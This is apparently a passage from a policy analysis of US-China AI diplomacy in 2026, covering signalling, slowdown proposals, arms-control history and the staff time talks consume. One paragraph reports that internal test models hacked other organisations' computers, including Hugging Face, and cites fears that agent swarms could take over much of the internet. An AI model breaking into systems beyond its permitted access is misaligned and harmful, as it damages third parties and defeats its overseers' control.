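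The respondents were ordinary Americans, and Chinese leaders may react differently. Respondents who most resembled political elites in age, sex, education, income and interest in politics gave much the same answers as everyone else, which slightly reduces this concern. Closing a base is also a real concession, unlike a request for talks. Still, the experiments give some reason to expect that Chinese officials will more readily suspect a hawkish American government of bad faith than of fear. They also suggest that the weaker side in a rivalry, which in AI is China, is the hardest to win over with a small gesture.

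### What Chinese officials and commentators have made of it

Even McGuire accepts that Beijing wanted a dialogue long before Trump agreed to one, and agreeing to China's request signals less weakness than asking for talks unprompted. But if Chinese officials mainly want relief from export controls, as the Carnegie Endowment says they did in Geneva, they may take American agreement to talks as a sign that chip controls are negotiable.

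Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy, now runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He went to Beijing shortly before that summit and, in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, describes meeting Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and national security strategists. All of them could list American policies: Pax Silica, which works with allies to secure the supply chain for chips; the Genesis Mission, a government programme to use AI in science; and a White House directive against distillation. They also knew which members of Congress had sponsored which bills. Their complaints came in the same order each time: export controls, limits on renting chips remotely, and blacklisted companies. Then they asked to shift the conversation from competition to "managed risk".

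The Chinese experts were asking an American for talks, and they sounded under pressure. Beall concludes that Trump's approach is working. But his account names nobody, and people who want export controls lifted will complain about them whether or not the controls hurt much. The experts may have listed their complaints in the same order because they had the same problems or because they had received the same briefing. The account does undermine the idea that Chinese insiders saw only an anxious America coming to them for help.

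Asia Times reported that Chinese commentary contains the idea that asking for talks signals weakness. In August, the news site Guancha described American alarm at Chinese models as "something close to panic" in its introduction to an interview with Cai Cuihong (Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026)).

A second reading became common in September, after Dario Amodei called on the leading laboratories to slow down. An editorial in Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) described the calls as a plan to keep market dominance, and noted that the same companies were still buying computing power and preparing to sell shares. The experts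 quoted in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China and were motivated by anxiety about a closing gap.

These commentators see both weakness and a trap. They say America fears losing its lead and is trying to persuade China to stop advancing. All three pieces respond to American executives and politicians rather than to an offer of government talks, and the commentators reject limits more than meetings. Two days before Qi's article, Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quoted Chinese experts who also saw American anxiety but concluded that the two countries should cooperate.

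Specialists tend to write about the talks without mentioning weakness. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued in *Foreign Policy* that sustained dialogue was a strategic necessity because the risks of frontier models cross borders, and was encouraged that laboratory heads in both countries were speaking more openly about safety. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an established foreign-policy think tank, that cited Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI risk had become a global issue and warned that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. The essay is the closest match to the idea that Beijing would learn of an American fear of AI, and it took the danger seriously.

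Chinese state media would probably call Americans anxious whatever Washington did, so China's behaviour is better evidence. If Beijing had concluded in May that Washington lacked resolve, it had an obvious chance to threaten to cancel the Shenzhen summit over the new chip rules in November, but Xi met Trump anyway. The case that Beijing is stalling is stronger. The talks started months later than Bessent had expected, and neither government has confirmed the session due in November. But China agreed to the incident channel in September, soon after Kimi K3 came out, when waiting should have looked most attractive. Chinese labs have kept releasing stronger models, as they did before anyone asked for talks, so their pace shows little about how Beijing read the request.

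### Arms control as struggle, and a president who wants a result

A more serious reason for worry is that the Chinese strategists McGuire cites see arms control as a struggle and Soviet concessions as a mistake. Beall heard the same view in person when he remarked to a counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the man replied.

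Someone who believes this will be slow to sign anything, and will suspect a strong America of trying to lock in its advantage. But he could also see the United States in the Soviet position, declining and negotiating because it can no longer compete. Some senior Chinese officials do see the United States as declining. Gewirtz cites an essay from late 2025 by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who wrote that American hegemony "is crumbling". Gewirtz grants that this is propaganda but worries that Xi hears something similar in private. An official who believes the United States is declining could take almost any American request as confirmation.

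Gewirtz also worries about Trump himself. Before the Beijing summit, Gewirtz said that Trump wanted "a win" and was already presenting the meeting as a huge one, while Beijing treated it as a test of wills. He feared that China would extract concessions. Fearon's logic of tied hands explains why it might. A president who promises voters a triumph will be embarrassed to come home with nothing, so his host can demand concessions in return for a success.

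Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* lists ways Washington has already eased the pressure on China. The armed forces moved carrier groups and missile defences from East Asia to the Middle East, and Pete Hegseth left Taiwan out of his 2026 speech in Singapore. China has not responded in kind. Around the May summit, a research centre at Fudan University noted that American officials seemed to play down the chip issue and leave room for movement. None of these steps was a request to discuss AI, but Chinese officials could judge American resolve from them, and would learn very little by comparison from a proposal to report AI accidents.

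An AI dialogue could even reduce the concessions an eager president would make to get a deal. "Minimum guardrails" gave Trump something to announce after Shenzhen, and as far as anyone knows he conceded nothing for it. Eagerness would become a danger again if Beijing learned that he needed an AI agreement by a certain date, such as the Miami summit in December, and withheld it until he offered a concession on chips or Taiwan.

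A routine meeting of specialists gives Beijing much less to exploit than a meeting between leaders. Gewirtz recalls that when Biden's staff prepared him and his advisers to meet Chinese leaders, they assumed the other side was learning from every exchange. Technical experts with a fixed agenda and no authority to bargain reveal less about a president's resolve than an hour alone with him would, and no one needs to present their monthly meeting as a great success.

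Refusing to talk would also make any later request more revealing. If Washington stayed silent for years and then called Beijing after a serious accident at an American laboratory, Chinese officials would know it had broken its own rule and reasonably conclude that it was desperate. This is the second case in the earlier example, where a strong America rarely asks, so a single request more than doubles the suspicion of weakness.

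## Whether talks lead to pressure to slow down

Specialists who meet every month to discuss the dangers of AI may eventually discuss slowing its development. This prospect worries opponents of talks even if nobody in Beijing sees the meetings as a sign of weakness. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, from one company's voluntary delay to a pause that governments agree on. If American laboratories slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the United States would lose some or all of its lead.

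People who make this argument fear that talks will first produce shared language, such as a statement that humans must keep control of AI. Commitments would follow, because officials want something new to announce at the next summit and campaigners ask what the government has done about the last statement. Those commitments would restrain only the side that kept them, probably the United States. An American laboratory that secretly broke a limit would have to stop its employees from telling a journalist, a court or a congressional committee, whereas the Chinese government could order a laboratory to carry on and punish anyone who talked.

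The process that leads from talks to a slowdown could fail at any step. Talks may produce no shared language, as in Geneva, which ended with two separate summaries. Officials may also not act on the language they agree. The 2024 nuclear statement has not led to any agreed procedures in two years, and nobody has defined the "minimum guardrails" of November 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives one reason why it is hard to turn words into commitments. At least nine American agencies have some role in governing frontier AI, but none is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on releases or conducting diplomacy with China, and the Chinese government has a similar problem. A treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, although a president could press companies to accept a limit without a treaty. A commitment hurts the United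 States alone if China breaks it, Washington keeps it, and American officials miss the breach or fail to respond.

### The naval treaty and the ban on biological weapons

The most developed version of this worry comes from supporters of dialogue. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before the Beijing summit in May, welcomes talks and crisis channels but warns that productive dialogues "can drift into binding constraints". R Street was also uneasy that the Treasury would lead the American side, because finance officials might want a summit to produce measurable commitments. As evidence, it cites one treaty that a country left and another that a country secretly broke.

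The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. According to R Street, the treaty seemed to work for about a decade, until Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction. By then, the other countries had planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

This account leaves out who gained from the limits. The treaty held Japan to 60% of American battleship tonnage when the United States could easily have outbuilt it, and many Japanese officers hated the treaty for that reason. Japan also left openly, giving notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later. The treaty was not the main reason the American navy was weak in the early 1930s, because Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaties allowed and did not pass a law to build up to the limits until 1934. After Japan refused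 new limits, the United States, Britain and France used an escape clause to allow themselves bigger guns and heavier battleships.

R Street omits two facts that would better support its argument. The treaty stopped the United States from strengthening its bases in Guam and the Philippines, which Japan later captured, and Japan built cruisers over the agreed weight limit while the treaty was still in force.

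The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is stronger evidence. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its existing programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The American government voiced suspicions in 1980, after anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk had killed more than 60 people, contrary to R Street's claim that the countries that complied never saw this coming. But it did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. A secret AI project that stayed hidden for that long would erase any plausible American lead.

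However, Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the United States signed the convention, largely because his government saw little military use for them alongside nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's secret stockpile gave it no obvious advantage, since using those weapons would have risked a nuclear war. Cheating on an AI agreement would be more tempting, because companies and armies can use a better model every day.

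Both treaties came out of talks that were meant to limit weapons from the start. The American secretary of state opened the Washington conference in 1921 by proposing that the great powers scrap warships, and diplomats negotiated the convention at a disarmament conference. The two histories are evidence of what can go wrong with an unverified or lopsided treaty, but not much evidence about whether a hotline or an exchange of testing methods is likely to lead to one.

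### Cold War agreements that went the other way

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a closer match for the incident channel. American and Soviet warships had been colliding with and harassing each other, so the two navies agreed on rules for close encounters and met every year to discuss breaches. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, which would have limited where the American navy could go. The Americans refused, and the agreement never included them. The annual meetings continued through the 1980s and never led to limits on the size or movement of either fleet.

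Limits can also favour the United States when both sides can check them. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two countries gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each country kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. After those inspections ended, Russia developed a missile that the treaty banned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and in 2019 the United States left it. This history supports R Street's concern about verification but weakens its case against signing any agreement.

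### Who wanted a slowdown in 2026

Some supporters of talks want them to lead to a slowdown. The Center for American Progress proposed five results for the September dialogue. One was an emergency line, and two weeks later the governments agreed to set one up. The two countries would also define a "genuine security threat" from AI, one serious enough to justify what the centre calls pacing the frontier. A working group would then meet regularly to discuss how to pace it. The other proposals were a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a statement by both presidents about the danger of losing control.

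This is very close to the sequence that opponents fear, in which a shared definition is followed by a standing group and then possibly by limits. The centre is open about this but says neither government needs to agree to a pause now. It wants both governments to have "real options available to them" if human control begins to fail. The two presidents did not announce a definition or a group on pacing.

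American companies had raised the idea months earlier. In June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, in a passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthropic did not offer to stop by itself. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, the company thought that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little, and that a useful one would need several laboratories, clear rules for starting and ending it, and oversight that everyone trusted. About a week later, Gizmodo reported, OpenAI asked for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary.

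Then AI models did some of what the companies had warned about. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and then mostly resumed. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

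OpenAI's chief scientist went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He wrote that the best argument he knew against slowing down was that defenders will need very capable AI to protect themselves from other AI.

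Two groups of Democrats in Congress published requests for AI diplomacy in September, and neither request included a slowdown. On 18 September, 29 members of the House wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their aims: shared safety standards and red lines, a crisis channel, controls on the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between researchers. Five days later, Senator Cantwell and her colleagues requested a formal agreement that would set standards for testing and include "technological verification" of its terms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Either request could still slow a laboratory down, because a red line limits what companies may build or release, and a test that a model must pass can delay it.

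### Who refused

Bessent rejected the idea of slowing down before he met He Lifeng. On 8 September, at an event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart, he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). The same day he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Trump said in September that slowing down would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

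Sacks used the same comparison with China to argue against domestic regulation. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, adding that he expected the rest of the world to ignore American rules. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* interprets his remarks partly as a reply to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government be able to block models that failed independent safety tests.

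K3 shows that a slowdown by the United States alone has become more dangerous, since a three-month delay matters more to a country four months ahead than to one eight months ahead. But that is an odd argument against talks, and Sacks supports limited ones. He complains that domestic rules bind American companies but not Moonshot, and the only ways to bind Moonshot too are to persuade Beijing or put enough pressure on it.

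### Where the pressure came from

The American government had already slowed its own companies by the time Bessent met He Lifeng. Fortune (2026) reported in July that officials had spent two months restricting new models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. The Center for American Progress calls this, in effect, a secret licensing system. It does not apply to Chinese open-weight models, so it restricted American companies but not their Chinese rivals. Opponents of talks expect that outcome from an agreement with Beijing, but Washington brought it about without one.

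These were mostly delays to releases. A company can keep training its next model while it waits for permission to sell the current one, so several weeks off the market probably shortened the United States' lead by less than that.

Pressure to slow down also came from the states, for reasons unrelated to diplomatic talks. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* describes state lawmakers introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace because residents objected to electricity costs, water use and noise.

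The companies worried about their own models and about one another. In mid-September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, both because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because of the Hugging Face attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with China, although he does not insist on strict order. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation with speed limits on self-improving AI but still rejected a complete pause.

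Amodei's call for everyone to slow down may also have had commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made it. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it also suggests that the company would have made it even if Bessent had not been meeting He Lifeng.

Talks could still strengthen this domestic pressure. Bessent and Trump defend their refusal to slow down by saying that China would not do so. If Chinese officials offered at a meeting to slow down, American campaigners could say the main objection no longer held. But Beijing could make such an offer without meaning it. This seems the most plausible way for talks to push the United States into a bad agreement.

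China did not press for a slowdown in September. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) note that its Foreign Ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". They think the reply reflected US-China rivalry and could change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. Beijing did press for more scrutiny of American companies. In early September, the state broadcaster CCTV posted that Washington should investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict models. The Center for American Progress notes that several state attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI, and that an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028.

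So far the talks have not changed the American position. Bessent refused a pause before the September session and promised no slowdown after it. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue he outlined in his November speech came "without a commitment to slow AI development". The dialogue has produced only shared language and a promise to communicate. But this record covers only about six months under a president who dislikes regulation. A later president who already wanted a slowdown might use the same dialogue to negotiate one.

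### What a bad agreement might cost on average

The expected loss from this risk is *p* × *q* × *m* months of lead. *p* is the chance that the talks cause the United States to commit to a slowdown it would otherwise have avoided, *q* is the chance that only the United States keeps the commitment, and *m* is the number of months of lead it would then lose. For example, the United States would lose six months if it worked at half speed for a year while China carried on as before.

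The numbers in the table are illustrative. The first row is a starting case, and each later row changes one number, except the last, which changes all three.

| Case | *p* | *q* | *m* | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 50% | 6 months | 0.15 months, or 5 days |
| A commitment is very unlikely | 1% | 50% | 6 months | 1 day |
| A commitment is quite likely | 40% | 50% | 6 months | 36 days |
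| China usually keeps its word | 5% | 20% | 6 months | 2 days |
| China almost always cheats | 5% | 90% | 6 months | 8 days |
| The slowdown is short | 5% | 50% | 3 months | 2 days |
| The slowdown is long | 5% | 50% | 12 months | 9 days |
| Everything goes badly | 40% | 90% | 12 months | 4.3 months |

If the American lead is four months, which is within the range of recent measurements, the starting case uses up about 4% of the lead and the last case uses up more than all of it.

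The chance of a commitment matters most here because reasonable estimates of it could differ most. Raising it from 1% to 40% multiplies the expected harm by 40, while the ranges for the other two numbers change the harm only four- or fivefold. Someone who thinks China will always cheat therefore has little to fear from a dialogue that is very unlikely to produce a commitment. The record of 2026 suggests that the chance is low under Trump's government, but it is much weaker evidence about his successors.

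In the starting case, there is a one-in-40 chance of losing six months, which is more than the whole lead. For anyone who thinks that falling behind China even once would be irreversible, the average loss of five days understates that risk.

The calculation also assumes that the talks can only add to the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the United States will slow down anyway, after an accident or under a new law, and that it would lose six months of its lead if China did not follow. If China would fail to follow 90% of the time without a dialogue, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.9 × 6, or 1.08 months. If an existing dialogue reduced that 90% to 70%, the expected loss would fall to 0.84 months. That reduction of 0.24 months is larger than the 0.15 months lost to the talks in the starting case. So the more likely a domestic slowdown becomes, the more an American who cares about the lead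 should want a way to bring China into it.

### Whether a mutual slowdown would cost any lead

Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give laboratories time to make their models safer without sacrificing the American lead. This is true for some kinds of limit. Suppose the United States is ahead by four months of progress at normal speed. If both countries work at half speed for a year, each makes six months of normal progress and the gap stays the same. China would need eight months to cover that gap at the slower speed, so the lead measured in time would double during the slowdown.

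A ceiling on capability would have the opposite effect. American laboratories would reach it first and stop, and Chinese ones would catch up about four months later. An equal cap on compute would also hurt the United States more than China, because compute is the largest American advantage. Whether the United States could stay ahead therefore depends largely on how pacing is defined, and Leicht and Singer point out that the industry has not yet decided whether to define it by what models can do, by compute or by how companies divide their resources.

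Any of these limits would also need verification. R Street thinks this is nearly impossible, because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. Monitoring chips and electricity use would partly solve this. Epoch AI's work on Horinger suggests that a large data centre would be hard to hide from satellites. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and inspectors would also have to account for the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

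Finding out what the chips are doing would require access to a laboratory's records. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, including to training processes. Bank supervisors in some countries similarly work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators. A treaty would require China to let evaluators trusted by Washington into its laboratories, and American companies to accept evaluators trusted by Beijing. Neither government has publicly offered this. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

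Verification could protect the American lead without being perfect or immediate. If both countries agreed to work at half speed and China secretly worked at full speed, China would gain half a month on the United States every month. A four-month lead would last eight months. If inspectors discovered the cheating after three months, the United States would lose only a month and a half of its lead, provided that American laboratories could then return to full speed quickly. Cheating that lasted as long as the Soviet biological weapons programme would put China far ahead.

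China may refuse any limit that preserves the American lead. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States will have to use threats to get a mutual one. The Washington Naval Treaty supports their argument, because its fixed ratio protected the American advantage over Japan for more than a decade, and resentment of that ratio was a large part of why Japan left.

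## How much diplomatic attention the talks use

Talks that never lead to a slowdown still take up officials' time. Race-to-win advocates who call them a distraction mean partly that the same officials could be doing something more useful, such as catching chip smugglers or persuading allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. This is a claim about opportunity cost, so it depends on what the officials would otherwise have done. A day in Geneva sets the United States back in the AI race if the official who went would have spent it closing a loophole in the chip rules, but not if she would have spent it on soya bean exports.

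Diplomatic attention is scarce. The American and Chinese presidents spend only a few hours a year together, few American officials understand both frontier AI and the Chinese government, and each meeting can cover only so many subjects. Trade, Taiwan, Iran and rare earths already compete for a place on the agenda.

### The count since 2024

The table lists the main official meetings at which the two governments have discussed AI.

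| Meeting | Most senior people present | AI's place on the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024, one day | A senior director from the National Security Council and an acting State Department envoy; the head of a Chinese Foreign Ministry department | The whole agenda |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | One subject among several |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | One subject among several |
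| New York, September 2026, one day, with staff staying for a second | The US treasury secretary and trade representative; a Chinese vice premier and trade negotiator | Part of a round of trade talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | One subject among several |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, about an hour | Trump and Xi | One subject among several |

The Geneva meeting was the only one devoted to AI, and neither government sent a minister. In New York, a trade truce topped the agenda and Washington was also pressing Beijing over rare-earth magnets, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Bessent told reporters that the day had focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related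 issues* (2026), mentions AI only in its last sentence. Neither government has said how many hours were spent on each subject.

Trade has taken far more time. TTNews (2026) reported in July that Bessent and He Lifeng had met regularly since early 2025 to discuss tariffs, rare earths and TikTok. They held five rounds of talks in 2025, each lasting about two days. Bloomberg Government's *Top US, Chinese Officials Pledge Cooperation on Trade Deal* (2025) describes a video call that December. In March 2026 the two delegations met in Paris and discussed supplies of yttrium, a rare earth used in jet engines, according to Euronews (2026). The Standard's *US Treasury's Bessent, China's He wrap up S Korea talks* reports that Bessent and He then talked for three hours at a South Korean airport on the eve of the Beijing summit. They spoke again by phone in July. The September session was the eighth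 round.

If AI took up half of the Sunday in New York, which is probably an overestimate, Bessent would have spent half a day on it, or about 5% of the roughly ten days he spent in trade rounds in 2025 alone. This leaves out preparation, which can take longer than a meeting, and any separate AI session in November. But trade talks also take preparation, so AI would be a large part of the total only if this estimate were far too low.

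The presidents would also have met without AI on the agenda. In November 2025, six months before they agreed to an AI dialogue, Bessent said that Trump and Xi might meet four times in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). The meetings were meant to preserve the trade truce. AI has therefore taken up some minutes at each meeting without requiring additional trips.

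Those minutes could still have displaced something more important. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that at the September summit Trump and Xi also discussed North Korea and Russia, opposed tolls on international waterways and agreed that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon, so AI evidently left room for other subjects. They did not settle the tariff cuts in Shenzhen, but AsiaOne notes that American officials had said before the trip not to expect an agreement on them, so a lack of time may not have been the reason. If anything, the other subjects have crowded out AI, since Trump came home from Shenzhen with "minimum guardrails" that he and Xi had not defined, either because they ran out of time or because they did not try.

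### Who enforces the chip rules

The people who pursue chip smugglers work for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The bureau's head told a House committee in July that enforcement was "spread too thin" and that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler, 2026). The bureau wanted to grow from 299 enforcement posts to 669, and from 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad to 65.

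Kessler blamed the number of cases and did not mention talks with China. The bureau's other problems also have causes closer to home:

- Most of its senior leaders took forced "early retirement" in the first two months of Trump's second term, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025).
- In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved, about a tenth of the bureau's budget, as Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported.
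- For 2026 the bureau asked for $303 million and 830 posts in the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). It got $235 million, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.
- Former officials accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of micromanagement and of failing to act on evidence of chip smuggling, in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

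The retirements and the withheld money came in early 2025, when the two governments were holding no official talks on AI safety. The shortage is also older than this administration. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the bureau's funded posts grew from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

Tariff work takes up the bureau's staff time more visibly than diplomacy does. The staff also run the investigations that a president needs before imposing tariffs on national security grounds. Kessler told the committee that they had opened more than a dozen, on products including lumber and trucks, and he asked for another $20 million for this work. A race-to-win advocate who wants the bureau to concentrate on chips has better reason to complain about these investigations than about diplomacy.

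An enforcement agent who traces a shipment of servers through Malaysia would have no obvious role at a meeting about testing AI models. Cancelling the meeting would not give the Bureau of Industry and Security another agent, because only Congress can fund more. The bureau has requested $450 million and 1,077 posts for fiscal year 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

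### The overlap among senior officials and specialists

There is more overlap among senior officials. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva, had also helped to design Biden's chip controls, so preparing for Geneva could have taken time away from that work. But it does not seem to have delayed the controls for long, since the Commerce Department issued large new packages of them in December 2024 and January 2025.

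In 2026 the overlap is mostly in one person, Bessent, who leads both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, runs the Treasury, and takes part in the administration's arguments about chips. He had publicly disagreed with Lutnick about chips before playing the disagreement down in November. His time is the most likely bottleneck. Still, the Commerce Department published its new restrictions on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the rule "long-awaited", and a critic might ask whether preparing for three summits contributed to the delay. We can't tell from the publication date, and a deliberate delay to please Beijing would be a different problem from a lack of time.

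Specialists' time is harder to replace than cabinet secretaries' time. Asia Society describes CAISI as the government's largest single pool of expertise in testing frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, and CAISI already helps run the classified tests. It has also had some turmoil, with the White House pushing out a new director in April after four days. The Energy Department has a second group of experts, who have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in top-secret facilities since 2024. If these experts flew to Beijing every month, someone else would have to test the models or the tests would be delayed.

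The same is true of work with allies. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind the Pax Silica supply-chain initiative, is among the people whom Asia Society considers plausible members of an AI delegation. The government also has fewer people to assign than it did in 2024. The State Department lost its envoy for emerging technology, whose office supplied one of the two leaders in Geneva, when the president changed. In May 2025 the White House put more than 100 National Security Council staff on leave, and in July the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 employees. Those totals do not show how many of these people knew about AI or China. The cuts make each remaining specialist's time more valuable, and so harder to spare for talks. They also suggest that the administration did not consider a shortage of this expertise its main constraint.

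A serious dialogue might take roughly the working time of two full-time officials, far fewer than the 370 extra enforcement posts that BIS wants. Suppose ten American specialists met their Chinese counterparts every month, and each spent one day in the meeting and three on preparation, travel and reporting back. That would take 480 working days a year. If only 20 people in the government have the right knowledge, this is more than a tenth of their combined working year. Meeting every three months would cut it to less than 4%.

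So far the talks have used almost none of this time. According to Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international conferences that both attended. The talks have taken so little time largely because they have had little substance. An advocate of the distraction argument can fairly point out that the dialogue Brookings wants would take much more. Bessent also expects the work to grow. In the November speech reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that more advanced AI would require the two countries to manage new kinds of risk together.

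The incident channel would also need staff, and EconoTimes found no announcement of any. Keeping one desk open all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. The State Department already runs a round-the-clock centre that exchanges arms-control notifications with other governments. Adding AI incidents to that centre's duties would probably require fewer new staff, as long as someone with technical knowledge was on call.

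### Why the Treasury leads

Giving the dialogue to Bessent saved time. Trump trusted him, and he already met his Chinese counterpart every few months, so AI could be added to the agenda of an existing meeting. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, met He Lifeng and the negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters, and that lower-ranking teams continued into Monday. Greer's office has just over 200 employees to handle trade with every country, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Enforcement Gets Funding Boost in President's Proposed Budget*, and a separate series of AI summits would have strained an agency of that size.

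The disadvantage is that none of the four men is an AI specialist. The Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the other agencies that want to take part. The Chinese delegation had a similar weakness. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade, while another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology. Neither the Commerce Ministry nor the Foreign Ministry can give orders to China's security services or armed forces.

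In July 2026, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that China wanted technical exchanges on AI rather than political talks and would take a month to decide which ministries to send. Washington had by then chosen its Treasury secretary. This is an odd reversal of Geneva, where the Americans brought technical people. The teams that stayed on in New York may well have included specialists, since Stanciuc names only the four senior men.

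Whether the arrangement saves attention overall depends on what happens after the senior officials leave. Brookings recommends pairing them with qualified experts, to avoid another mismatch like the one in Geneva. Bessent could open a session, hand it to CAISI and go back to tariffs, which would take him an hour or two. If he keeps the subject to himself, the specialists lose no time, but he has to negotiate the definition of a serious AI incident alongside trade in rare earths and soya beans. A bad definition could take up far more official time later, if a Chinese alert arrives and nobody in Washington knows whether to take it seriously. The two sides left New York without a date, place or format for their next AI meeting, which suggests that nobody yet had the job of running the dialogue from day to day.

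### Meetings outside government

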